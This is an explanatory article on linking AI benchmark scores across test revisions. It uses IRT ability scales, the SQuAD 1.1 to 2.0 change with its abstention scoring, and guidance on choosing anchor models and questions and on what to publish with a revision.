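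Some published indices change their own scale, which makes linking necessary. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs most available models through a common set of tests, combines the results into one index and rescales it whenever it revises the tests. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) studies how quickly a model loses customers as better ones appear. Because the index could not measure improvement across revisions, the paper instead estimates one ability per model with IRT, using the scores on the separate benchmarks. Zero on its scale is the ability of GPT-4o as released in May 2024, and one unit is one standard deviation among the models on sale.

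The IRT scale covers 88% of the models they studied. For some purposes they instead use a chain-linked index, which joins successive versions of the original index and covers every model. Chain-linking is simple, but an error at one join affects every later comparison across it. Their estimate of how strongly capability influences demand was stable when they measured capability with different sets of benchmarks. This supports using the scale for their purpose, but it doesn't test whether a given revision was linked correctly.

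Old benchmarks remain useful for such scales after the best models have mastered them. An easy test such as MATH-500 can still separate weak models that all score near zero on a hard one such as AIME. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, fitted a separate curve to each of 148 benchmarks and tested how well the resulting ability estimates predicted rankings on held-out tests. Using all the eligible benchmarks instead of a selected ten raised the average rank correlation from 0.804 to 0.839 among models with at least three scores on those ten.

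### One ability or two?

All these methods assume that both versions measure the same ability. That may not hold for SQuAD 2.0, which requires a system to recognise when there is no answer as well as to find answers. Two systems could find answers equally well and have the same score on SQuAD 1.1, but differ widely on SQuAD 2.0. If both score 85 on the answerable questions, but one abstains correctly on 80% of the unanswerable questions and the other on 50%, their overall scores are 82.6 and 67.9. A link from SQuAD 1.1 would give both systems the same estimate, however many anchor models were used.

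The line fits the seven SQuAD systems well because their abilities to answer questions and to abstain rose together. Stronger pretrained models were better at both, and all seven systems had trained on the new unanswerable questions. Systems with a different training history don't fit the line, as FLAN didn't. Claude Opus 4.6 departs from it in the opposite direction because it was better at abstaining than at matching the reference answers.

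IRT can represent more than one ability. Rodriguez and colleagues briefly tried a version in which each system has several skills and each question requires them to different degrees. But linking two skills across versions would require anchors for both, and SQuAD 1.1 has no questions that measure abstention. At most, one can link the ability to find answers, while abstention needs a new scale that starts with SQuAD 2.0.

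The answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 could have served as anchors, because they all come from SQuAD 1.1. But they are harder in the new version, because systems can abstain and wrongly do so on some of them. They work as anchors only if systems answer them under the old rules, with abstention turned off. The makers could have tested this on the older systems too, since Stanford's platform stored the submitted programs.

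### What to publish with a revision

In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) recommend that benchmark makers run the same systems on both versions, with matching tasks where possible, and report how scores and rankings change. If all the scores shift by about the same amount and the ranking holds, they can present the versions as a linked series. Otherwise, readers should treat them as separate tests. This advice concerns AI agents but applies equally well to reading benchmarks. On SQuAD, the ranking of the seven systems held except for one swap, between BiDAF++ and DocQA + ELMo. The shifts ranged from 5 to 20 points, which is far from uniform, but they were closer to uniform on the logit scale, where they ranged from 0.80 to 1.12.

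The anchor models should cover the full range of scores and come from different families. Costa's estimates suggest using about 20 to 30 of them, more than were available for any of the small links above. Benchmark makers should say which models they froze and which they retrained, and report the two groups separately. At least some anchors should have downloadable weights, because Zhang and colleagues found that developers stop offering a model about sixteen months after its release. An anchor available only as an online service may be gone before the next revision.

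Anchor questions should stay unchanged in wording, answer key and scoring rule, and the makers should keep them secret if they want to use them again. Their difficulty should also match the models' abilities. In IRT, a question provides a²P(1 − P) of information about a test-taker, where a is the question's discrimination and P is the chance of a correct answer. This is greatest when P is one half. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed 11 popular benchmarks in *Lost in Benchmarks?* and found that even the hardest questions rarely had a difficulty above 1.0, while the best models had abilities well above 3.0. With a discrimination of 1, a model with an ability of 3 answers a question of difficulty 1 correctly 88% of the time, and the question provides less than half as much information as one of difficulty 3. Anchors taken only from a saturated old version would therefore be poor at linking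 the strongest models' scores on the two versions.

Using more anchor questions also makes the linked scores more precise. If a model answers 80% of the anchor questions correctly, its score on them has a margin of error of about ±4 points with 400 questions and ±2 with 1,600. Benchmark makers should include this uncertainty in the linked scores, as the Duolingo procedure does, and publish the interval for the slope along with the scale on which they calculated it.

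For a revision like SQuAD 2.0, a useful release would report these figures for every anchor model:

- the score on the old answerable questions when the model has to answer
- the score on the same questions when it may abstain
- the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstains
- the overall score, next to the score for always abstaining
- the results before and after any corrections to the answer key, on the same questions.

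People should take both versions under one procedure as well, so that the human baseline can serve as another anchor.

Publishing the models' answers to individual questions would let others calculate all of this. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which describes a shared repository of evaluation results, uses such data to fit one IRT model to several unrelated datasets. On the resulting scale, questions from the word-puzzle test Wordle Arena were generally harder than those from the science test GPQA Diamond and varied more in difficulty. Average scores alone could not have supported that comparison. With such data for both versions of SQuAD, researchers could check whether each shared question had changed in difficulty, remove those that had, and recalculate the link without running any system again.
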